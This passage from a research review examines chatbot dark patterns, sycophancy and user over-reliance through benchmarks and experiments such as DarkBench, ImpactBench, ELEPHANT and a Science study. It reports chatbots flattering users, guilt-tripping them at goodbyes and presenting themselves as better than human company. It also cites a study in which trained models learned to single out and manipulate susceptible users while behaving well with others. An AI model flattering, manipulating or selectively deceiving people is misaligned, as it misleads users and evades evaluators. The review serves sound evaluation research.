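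The patterns most relevant to emotional dependence are playacting and simulated vulnerability. A playacting chatbot may discuss a film it claims to have watched. One that simulates vulnerability may act disappointed or neglected when the user wants to leave. Joshi and colleagues cite a study by De Freitas and colleagues in which companion chatbots responded to 37% of attempted goodbyes with guilt or fear of missing out. These tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Simulated vulnerability is therefore one of the few entries in the taxonomy with a measured effect on users, although continued engagement after a goodbye is not the same as dependence. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a narrower category of "relationship-based" deceptive patterns.

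### Whether a dark pattern needs intent

The 37 patterns include hallucinations, which are false statements that chatbots present as fact. Companies rarely want these, but Joshi and colleagues include them because they define dark patterns from the user's perspective, regardless of intent. A chatbot's replies depend on its training data, its fine-tuning and the user's messages, so it can produce a manipulative reply that nobody planned. The researchers argue that design still matters because some platforms show patterns that others do not. If two chatbots respond differently to the same message, the worse response was probably avoidable.

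Other researchers make intent part of the definition. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for them to express their preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions. This limits the accusation to people who deserve it. But outsiders can rarely tell what designers knew, and the definition favours a company that never checks how its chatbot affects people.

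Legal definitions are narrower than CDT's, though not always because they require intent. Joshi and colleagues explain that the law focuses on unfair or deceptive trade practices that lead people to give up something of value, such as money or data. Such a definition might not cover someone who becomes unhealthily attached to a free chatbot. California's privacy law refers to interfaces "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect" of impairing a user's autonomy or choice. Strahilevitz (2022) pointed out in a presentation to the state's privacy regulator that this wording doesn't require fraud. Mathur and colleagues, however, counted the same law among the definitions that involve intent, so experts differ over what it requires.

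Engineered reliance does not depend on intent, so an evaluator can measure it without settling this dispute. But leaving out intent makes evidence of an effect more important, because if an evaluator can show neither intent nor an effect, calling a feature a dark pattern means little more than that some researchers object to it.

Hallucinations are hard to classify as a dark pattern because it may not be feasible to build a chatbot that never invents facts. It makes more sense to examine the confident tone in which a chatbot states invented facts, since the company can change that.

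### Whether users notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people recognise dark patterns in a chatbot's replies. They also left intent out of their definition of dark patterns. They used earlier taxonomies and 482 reported incidents involving language models or chatbots to identify 11 patterns in five categories: engagement, beliefs, privacy, decisions and transparency.

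They then interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had each used a language model at least five times in the past month. Each person read 11 scenarios, one for each pattern, each with two possible chatbot replies. One reply contained the pattern and the other was neutral but similar in length and tone. In the scenario for sycophancy, a user has stopped taking their medication and feels they are on a spiritual path. The sycophantic reply praises their courage, while the neutral one recommends talking to a healthcare provider. The researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without revealing that one of them contained a dark pattern.

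| Pattern | Category | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emotional and sexual intimacy | Engagement | 31 of 34 |
| Brand favouritism | Decisions | 31 of 34 |
| Simulated authority | Decisions | 29 of 34 |
| Interaction padding (needless length or questions) | Engagement | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | Engagement | 17 of 34 |
| Opaque training data | Transparency | 15 of 34 |

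Shi and colleagues report that, overall, participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 comparisons (83%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%). Interviewers explained the pattern to anyone who had missed it, so the higher figure may include people who recognised it only after the explanation.

Detection rates for individual patterns depend heavily on the scenario. In the simulated intimacy scenario, a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old, which few people would overlook. About half the participants missed the flattery and the padding, which look much more like a chatbot's normal behaviour. They often mistook flattery for politeness and padding for thoroughness.

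People would probably notice even less in everyday use, where nobody asks them about manipulation or shows them a neutral reply for comparison. One participant found the praise for stopping medication "heart-warming" until she read the neutral reply and began to wonder whether stopping was a mistake.

Even when participants recognised a dark pattern, they preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases (18%), often because they found it comforting, convenient or fun. A warning label might therefore have little effect on some users.

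Participants also disagreed about who was responsible. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it produced dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six blamed the user in the flattery scenario. These answers are opinions about blame, so an evaluator can't use them to determine what caused the over-reliance.

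The participants judged replies written for an imaginary user, so the study did not measure whether the patterns changed what anyone believed or did.

### Linking a pattern to its effect

Evaluators can borrow a method for measuring effects from an experiment on website design. Luguri and Strahilevitz surveyed a large sample of American adults about privacy, then told them they had been signed up for a data protection plan with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the choice to accept or decline the plan.

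The control group saw no dark patterns. The mild version labelled acceptance as "recommended" and hid the way to decline behind "Other options". Anyone who clicked that had to select a statement saying they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version also showed as many as three screens of information with ten-second countdowns, then a final question where choosing "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

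| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who quit count as declining |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The design effect was therefore 15 percentage points for the mild version and 31 points for the aggressive one, or 14 and 26 points if people who quit count as declining. By the attributable fraction from the previous section, the mild patterns account for (26 − 11) / 26, or about 58%, of acceptances in the mild group. Without the control group, the researchers could not have known that 11% would have accepted anyway.

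Complaints would have been a poor guide to these effects. The mild patterns more than doubled acceptance without making people noticeably angrier. About 13% of people in the aggressive group expressed anger, compared with 6% in each of the other two groups.

In a second experiment with 3,777 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz varied dark patterns separately. The effect depended on education. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no more than a high school diploma, but only from 17.8% to 22% among those with at least a bachelor's degree. In another test, 33.4% of people accepted the plan by answering a question with a confusing double negative, and only half of them knew they had accepted it.

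Patterns also differ in strength. In a preliminary field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to vary the cookie banners people saw. Hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual changes had less. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns. The number of patterns in a product is therefore a poor measure of their combined effect, and a high acceptance rate is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

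An evaluator could test the chatbot patterns in the same way, by turning each into a comparison between two designs:

| Pattern | User tendency it could exploit | Comparison design | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | Treating computers as authorities | Same answers, no claims of expertise | Wrong answers accepted |
| Selective framing and sycophancy | Preferring agreement | Same knowledge, but corrects mistakes | Mistaken beliefs kept |
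| Prolonged conversation | Taking the easiest next step | Stops once it has answered the question | Time spent beyond what the user planned |
| Playacting and simulated vulnerability | Responding to a chatbot as if it were a person | Same help, no claims of feelings | Attachment without matching benefit |

A taxonomy of dark patterns tells evaluators which behaviours to look for. Tests such as DarkBench, which checks language models for behaviours like brand bias and sycophancy, can measure how often a model displays a pattern. To find out whether the pattern increases reliance, evaluators still have to observe people using a chatbot with the pattern and one without it.

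Isolating the effect of a dark pattern is harder with a chatbot than with a web page. A designer can remove a countdown timer without changing anything else on the page, but training a model to flatter less may also change its accuracy or the length of its answers. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by scripting both replies. With a live chatbot, an evaluator has to check what else changed before attributing the result to the change in flattery.

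## Tests of chatbot behaviour without human participants

A benchmark is a fixed set of test messages with a standard method for scoring a model's replies. It can show how often a chatbot flatters its users or tries to keep them talking, without any users taking part.

In most of these tests, researchers define a behaviour, write messages likely to bring it out, and send them to the model. A second language model then grades each reply against a rubric, a written description of what counts as the behaviour. People also grade a sample of the replies to check the grading model's accuracy.

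Two graders will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a grading model and a person agree on 80% of replies, and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### DarkBench

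Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built an early example, *DarkBench*. They described six behaviours, wrote sample messages for each, used language models to generate more, and edited the results into a set of 660 messages. They sent each message once to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and used three grading models to check all 9,240 replies.

| Behaviour | What the graders looked for | Average rate |
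|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to build a friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as advice on committing crimes | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

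The average across all six categories was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Differences between models were much larger within single categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet implied that it was a person in 1% of the relevant replies, compared with 76% for Mixtral 8x7B. Both models received the same messages, so the difference comes from the models themselves, and developers could evidently avoid the behaviour.

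The researchers wrote the messages to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% figure does not mean that half of ordinary conversations contain one. Kran and colleagues describe some models as "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the rates do not show whether anyone intended this.

The grading models had biases too. The Gemini grader was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini's own replies, which is a good reason to use graders from several companies.

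### Newer models and longer conversations

The models tested in DarkBench are now out of date, but researchers have built similar tests for newer ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In most of the test, they scored only the reply to a user's opening message, but they also collected 229 conversations in which the first problem appeared later. The opening messages became public in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out that September, so their developers could have trained them on the test, a risk for any public benchmark.

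*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It uses 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. For each criterion, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user for up to six turns and applied pressure at set points, for example by repeating a request or mentioning a deadline. A third, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the conversation. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 conversations.

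The chatbots showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. Scores also varied more between chatbots for avoiding harm, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbots did especially poorly on emotional dependence, avoiding harmful behaviours only 35% of the time. They avoided pet names and terms of endearment in 13.3% of the relevant conversations, and avoided inviting further conversation in only 1.7%. The last figure is less alarming if the graders counted ordinary offers of further help as invitations.

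Testing only a chatbot's first reply can miss behaviour that appears when the user persists. In one conversation, a simulated user described feeling unheard after a sister responded to their work stress with unwanted advice, and asked whether Gemini 3.7 Flash understood them better. Gemini at first distinguished its responses from human understanding, but when the user pressed the point, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

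The pressure also limits how far the scores generalise. Reviewers judged it significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against treating failure rates as estimates of how chatbots behave in everyday use.

The grading model matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.67, but the experts did not always agree with each other. On four criteria that several experts assessed, pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. A low score on a disputed criterion may therefore reflect a disagreement about what a good chatbot should do. The ranking also needs checking with another grader, because the grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the two highest-scoring models, and the other, GPT-5.6 Terra, belongs to the same family.

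### Testing for sycophancy when there is no right answer

It is easy to recognise sycophancy when a user states a false fact and the chatbot agrees. Requests for personal advice are harder because there may be no correct answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, approached this problem through the sociological idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. They measured four ways a chatbot can protect a user's face too much:

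- **Validation:** it approves of the user's feelings or point of view.
- **Indirectness:** it gives vague suggestions when the user needs clear guidance.
- **Framing:** it accepts a doubtful assumption in the user's question.
- **Moral sycophancy:** it takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 chatbot models protected the user's self-image about 45 percentage points more often than people did. However, a model's replies could differ from people's because it has learned different social norms.

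Their test for moral sycophancy avoids this problem. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, choosing cases in which readers had sided with the writer. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. The researchers then gave both versions to each model and asked whether the writer of each was at fault. A model with consistent standards, whatever they are, should not clear both people. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of conflicts.

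DarkBench's rate for sycophancy is much lower, at 13%, but the results do not contradict each other because the two tests measure different things. The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests agreement with users' factual claims, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

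The same sycophancy score can also have different causes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed a model to agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. A grader that saw only the replies told these apart with only 57.8% accuracy, but the researchers separated them perfectly using the model's internal activity. Two chatbots with the same score might therefore need different fixes.

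### The model and the product

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), a connection meant for software developers. The public usually uses a website or app, where the company may add instructions, memory and safety filters. Klem and Peters ran ELEPHANT's tests on four chatbots both ways, collecting 57,000 replies. The table shows how often they found sycophancy across its four types.

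| Chatbot | Through the API | Through the public website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic on their websites than through their APIs. DeepSeek was less sycophantic on its website, mainly because it cleared both people in a conflict only 43% of the time there, compared with 82.3% through the API. An evaluator who tests only the API could therefore overestimate or underestimate the sycophancy the public sees.

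These differences are useful evidence about design because each company offers both versions. If ChatGPT is less sycophantic through the API than on the website, OpenAI can evidently provide a less sycophantic version. But the study can't show which part of the website caused the difference. Some of the behaviour may also be harmless, since ELEPHANT can count ordinary politeness or empathy as sycophancy.

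### What simulated users can and cannot tell us

Researchers can also have language models play the users they want to study, and can then assign personality traits to these simulated users at random. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, used this method to vary the user and the chatbot separately.

The researchers gave each simulated user one of 13 traits, such as extraversion, little experience with AI, or attachment anxiety (a worry about being rejected or abandoned). The assistant was neutral, sycophantic or "prosocial", meaning it encouraged the user's independence. In half the set-ups, it also had some facts about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions. The researchers ran 23,400 conversations using 13 combinations of models.

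Yan and colleagues measured how often simulated users treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by confiding in it or asking what it thought. They chose this outcome because people who see a mind in an AI tend to trust it more, but did not measure reliance itself.

Nine of the 13 traits increased the rate of such messages, by about 3 to 13 percentage points. Attachment anxiety had the largest effect, at 13.4 points. Making the assistant sycophantic raised the rate by only 1 point, and making it prosocial did not raise it at all. Neither change was statistically significant. The instructions did change the assistant's behaviour, since the sycophantic version presented itself as having a mind 15.2 points more often than the neutral one.

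The experiment gave the user's traits an advantage over the chatbot's style, so this result may not mean that personality matters and design does not. A trait was an instruction to the model playing the user, so it directly changed what that model wrote, whereas the chatbot's style could affect the user only through the chatbot's replies.

The results also depended on which model played the user. Attachment anxiety raised the rate by 24 points with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the user, but by 1.6 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. The overall share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind also varied, from 17.8% to 52.9%. If two simulators give such different results for the same trait, at least one of them simulates real people poorly, and the simulation alone can't show which one.

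Simulated users can also understate the effect of design. Yan and colleagues cite a parallel study with simulated and real users, in which the AI's characteristics affected the real users much more. They also warn against treating their result as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe. Evaluators can use simulations to choose which traits to study in people, but not to determine how much over-reliance comes from the user.

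### How sycophancy enters a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, often using ratings of its replies from people or another AI. They may also add information about the user when the chatbot is in use. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for sources of sycophancy at each of these later stages.

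Agreement counted as sycophantic only when it was inappropriate. A grading model first assessed whether the user's claim was sound, then whether the reply should have challenged it. On 299 examples, the model matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

The researchers first examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot replies. If people generally reward flattery, the chosen reply should usually be the more agreeable one.

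| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreeable replies was weak, and much of it appeared where agreement was appropriate. But some parts of the data rewarded inappropriate agreement. When users made unsound moral claims, Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Cheng and colleagues also found that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. The two studies are compatible, but the size of the problem depends on who rates the replies and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model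 on the datasets, so they could not measure how much sycophancy this preference would produce.

For the second source, the researchers did train models. Developers often use an AI judge to reward replies that show qualities such as empathy or supportiveness. The researchers asked a language model to turn 20 such values into grading rubrics without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also wrote a rubric favouring the opposite of each value, and used the rubrics to train separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model.

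After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was positive for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end. Models trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so emphasising the values added about 2 points. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

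The starting model and training method stayed the same, so the difference comes from the rubrics. A company can make a chatbot more sycophantic while trying only to make it kind, as the earlier tests of warm models also suggest.

The third source was personalization. The researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user, followed by a message written to elicit agreement with that user. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the additional text alone did not cause the increase.

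Every model became more sycophantic with the matching profile. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Placing a long conversation between the profile and the user's message weakened the effect. A company could therefore reduce this kind of sycophancy without retraining the model, for example by leaving out the profile when a user asks a factual question.

The effects of the rubrics and profiles do not show which matters more in real products. The rubric effects came from one small model and hand-picked values, while the profile effects came from 14 larger models and invented users.

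### When only some users are at risk

Training can lead a chatbot to behave badly only towards certain people, as Williams and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models to win positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easier to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Using another AI to filter out bad replies helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

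An average score would barely show manipulation that affects only a small group of users. If a chatbot manipulated 2% of users every time and nobody else, the measured rate would be 2% in a test with a representative mix of users. Testers would need to include susceptible users and report their results separately.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since shown that current models also respond differently to different users, although they tested for sycophancy, not manipulation. When given no user profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14% of those in which the user seemed open to it. The models may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need it. The finding about rubrics also complicates using AI judges as a safeguard, because a judge's instructions can reward agreement. Developers can overlook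 such problems before release, as OpenAI did with a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew for being too agreeable.

### From the chatbot's behaviour to the user's

Over-reliance on facts depends on both the chatbot's answer and the user's response:

> Share of answers that are wrong and accepted = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users accept

The tests in this section measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not how often users accept them. Suppose a flattering chatbot gives wrong answers to 30 of every 100 questions and a plain one to 10. If users accept half the wrong answers from each, the flattering chatbot causes 15 mistakes and the plain one five. But if users find the flattery suspicious, they might accept only 20% of the flattering chatbot's wrong answers and 80% of the plain one's. The flattering chatbot would then cause six mistakes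 and the plain one eight, so users would over-rely more on the plain chatbot even though it scores better on the benchmark.

The same problem applies to manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as successful only if a person changes their view, and a benchmark without human participants cannot measure that change.

Counting how often a chatbot shows a behaviour also does not measure how strongly that behaviour influences people. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used five of the DarkBench patterns. Sycophancy was the rarest pattern in DarkBench, but it had the highest compliance rate in this study. Participants followed the chatbot's recommendation 77% of the time and flagged the sycophancy only 4% of the time. However, every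 group encountered the dark patterns, so the study did not measure the effect of including them.

These tests are even further from measuring emotional dependence, because ImpactBench ends each conversation after six turns and Yan and colleagues stopped theirs after ten exchanges.

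## Single-session experiments on sycophancy, warmth and persuasion

In most experiments on flattery and warmth, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, let them read or chat for a few minutes, and ask what they believe or intend to do. The conclusions researchers can draw about design depend on how the versions differ.

### When a chatbot takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three experiments on people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel. Some of the team also worked on ELEPHANT. "Prosocial intentions" here means intentions to apologise or otherwise put things right.

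*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done, and reported that the models did so 49% more often than people. This figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, which would make the relative difference larger than 49%. When people answered open-ended requests for advice, 39% of their clear verdicts endorsed the user's action. Counts in an earlier version of the paper give a rate of about 87% for the average model. Both rates exclude replies without an explicit verdict, which made up more than half of every model's answers.

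The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. In all four, readers had sided against the writer. One writer had announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's Christmas gathering, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply telling them either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't. The reply's tone was friendly for half the participants and machine-like for the rest.

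The second experiment, with 801 people, used only the machine-like replies, but some participants were told that a person had written them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a live chatbot. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, both on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower each average rating was with the sycophantic replies.

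| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, source label varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Even there, sycophancy made people feel 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues also examined participants' messages to the other person in the dispute, and found an apology or admission of fault in 75% of those written after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

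In the live chat, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on these single-session ratings. An intention to come back is much weaker evidence of dependence than a change in behaviour over several weeks.

Many users would not have recognised the flattery. According to a Stanford news article (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic-sounding language. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, the model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. After the live chats, 7% of participants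 with the sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical one.

### What to compare flattery with

The critical chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared approval with condemnation, rather than with a chatbot that merely left out the flattery.

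Participants' average rating of how much they were in the right was about 5.2 after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. If a plain chatbot would have left them at 4.7, flattery would account for only half of this design effect and criticism for the other half. Participants gave these ratings only after the conversation, so the results cannot show which chatbot moved them further from where they started.

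A neutral version would be hard to build because, as Cheng and colleagues found, people often read "neutral" replies as approval. No company would sell the comparison version, but the sycophantic one resembled real products of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations, both approved of the user about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did.

A better alternative might be a chatbot that withholds its verdict and asks how the other person saw things. The sycophantic chatbot brought up the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical one. This could partly explain why its users were less willing to make amends, but the researchers did not vary this factor separately.

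It is also unclear how many people in the live chat were mistaken. The imagined disputes can be judged against the forum's verdict, though that standard is debatable. For the live chat, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts in which either side could have a reasonable case. The sycophantic chatbot clearly influenced what people thought of their own conduct, but some of them may have been in the right.

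In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment *Science* later published on the study, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments established a causal link but raised questions about method and interpretation. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, a blog post by Simanaitis (2026) that quotes the exchange, Meng doubted that highly rated online comments and expert answers capture how people respond to each other in real life, since people flatter each other too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

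In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers agreed that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot for advice, editing and a neutral outside opinion. For their baseline, they had used judgements by people with no stake in the conflict, and found similar results with paid online workers. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often.

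Meng's objection affects the 49% figure much more than the experiments. If friends flatter each other as much as chatbots do, chatbots are not unusually sycophantic. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot would still make people less willing to apologise than talking to a critical one, because that result comes from comparing two chatbots.

### Sycophancy and user traits

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, not just people who are already vulnerable. They base this partly on statistical models that include participants' age, gender, personality, use of AI and attitude to AI. The 2025 version of the paper gives the figures for the live chat. The table compares the effect of the sycophantic chatbot with the differences associated with two traits.

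| Outcome | Sycophantic instead of critical chatbot | Attitude to AI one point more positive | Agreeableness one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.06 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −0.51 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.51 | +0.43 | +0.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.30 | +0.37 | +0.10 |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.31 | +0.41 | +0.11 |

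The columns have different units, so the largest number in a row does not necessarily identify the main cause. The first column shows the whole effect of switching from one chatbot to the other. The others show the difference associated with one point on a trait scale, and people can differ by several points. Two users whose attitudes to AI are two points apart would differ by about 0.74 in their trust in the chatbot's competence, more than twice the effect of sycophancy. A fair comparison would multiply each trait's figure by how much people typically differ on that trait.

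The chatbot's behaviour clearly had more influence on whether people felt they were in the right than their attitude to AI or their agreeableness, which made almost no difference. The choice of units hardly affects this comparison. The user's attitude to AI may matter as much as the flattery, or more, for trust and the wish to return. An evaluator who measured only trust could therefore conclude that the problem lies mainly with users, while one who measured people's judgements of themselves would blame the design.

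The trait figures are less secure than the figures for sycophancy because the researchers assigned chatbots at random but could not assign traits. Participants also described their attitude to AI after the conversation, so a pleasant chat could have improved it.

In the first experiment, there was some evidence that sycophancy had a larger effect on people with a more positive attitude to AI. For each additional point of positive attitude, sycophancy increased the feeling of being in the right by an extra 0.31 points. The researchers did not find a reliable difference of this kind in the live chat, but they could have missed one, since detecting differences between groups of users takes many more participants than detecting an average effect.

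### The same words from a person or a machine

The second experiment tests automation bias directly. Participants read identical replies, but some thought a person had written them and others thought an AI had. If people defer to machines, the replies should have influenced participants more when labeled as AI-written.

Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as written by a person or an AI made no significant difference to how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Nor did the label significantly change the effect of sycophancy. But participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it. They rated its competence 0.56 points higher and its integrity 1.09 points higher, and they were more inclined to return to the same source.

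This is some of the best evidence that the content of a reply can cause the problem even if people give machines no special deference. It also suggests that reminding people they are talking to an AI will not protect them from its flattery. The researchers cite a separate study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The test does not rule out every contribution from the user, since someone who accepts confident opinions from anybody would be swayed under both labels. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, increasing their feeling of being in the right by an extra 0.72 points and reducing their willingness to make amends by an extra 0.52. Automation bias may work partly through the same belief that the source is a neutral judge. But participants rated the adviser's objectivity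 after reading its verdict, and may have called it objective because they had already accepted that verdict.

An older and much smaller experiment found the opposite. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, asked 48 French speakers 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness. Half the participants had help from "COCCO", which they believed was a chatbot, and half from "Hugo", who they believed was a researcher. An experimenter sent the messages for both, following the same script. On half the questions, the assistant disputed the participant's answer, whether or not it was correct.

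| After the assistant disputed the answer | Changed it for the "chatbot" | Changed it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| All disputed answers | 64% | 31% |
| Assistant gave a hint without being asked | 73% | 47% |
| Assistant gave no hint | 50% | 13% |

These large differences fit the idea that people defer to machines, but the label was not the only thing that varied. COCCO usually replied in about two seconds, and Hugo in about twelve, with a typing indicator. Hugo also had a smiling photograph, varied his wording more and left in small typing errors. COCCO announced 265 times that it was about to give a hint, while Hugo did so twice. A company can change a chatbot's speed and phrasing, so some of the apparent automation bias could be an effect of design.

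Amiot and colleagues also had only 24 people in each group, and they acknowledge that participants with COCCO may have thought the study was testing the chatbot and that they should follow its advice. The assistant disputed both right and wrong answers, so changing an answer could also improve it. The percentages therefore measure compliance, only some of which was over-reliance.

The studies may also disagree because people see machines as better judges of plants than of family quarrels. However, Amiot and colleagues cite experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore in which participants gave advice more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's, even in social tasks such as predicting a song's place in the charts or whether two people would be attracted to each other. An evaluator should therefore run the label test on the kind of question people actually ask the chatbot, and change only the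 label.

### Warmth and the decision to check

Warmth can increase over-reliance in two ways. It can make a chatbot give more wrong answers, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found when they trained models to be warmer, or it can make people more willing to accept wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) isolated the second effect by changing the tone while keeping the facts the same.

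The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three of the questions and wrong for the other three. To create the warm answers, the researchers had a chatbot rewrite the neutral ones with emotional words and emojis. They added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of further help at the end.

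Participants could also ask the chatbot questions, search the web or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which sites they visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants to remember whether they had checked.

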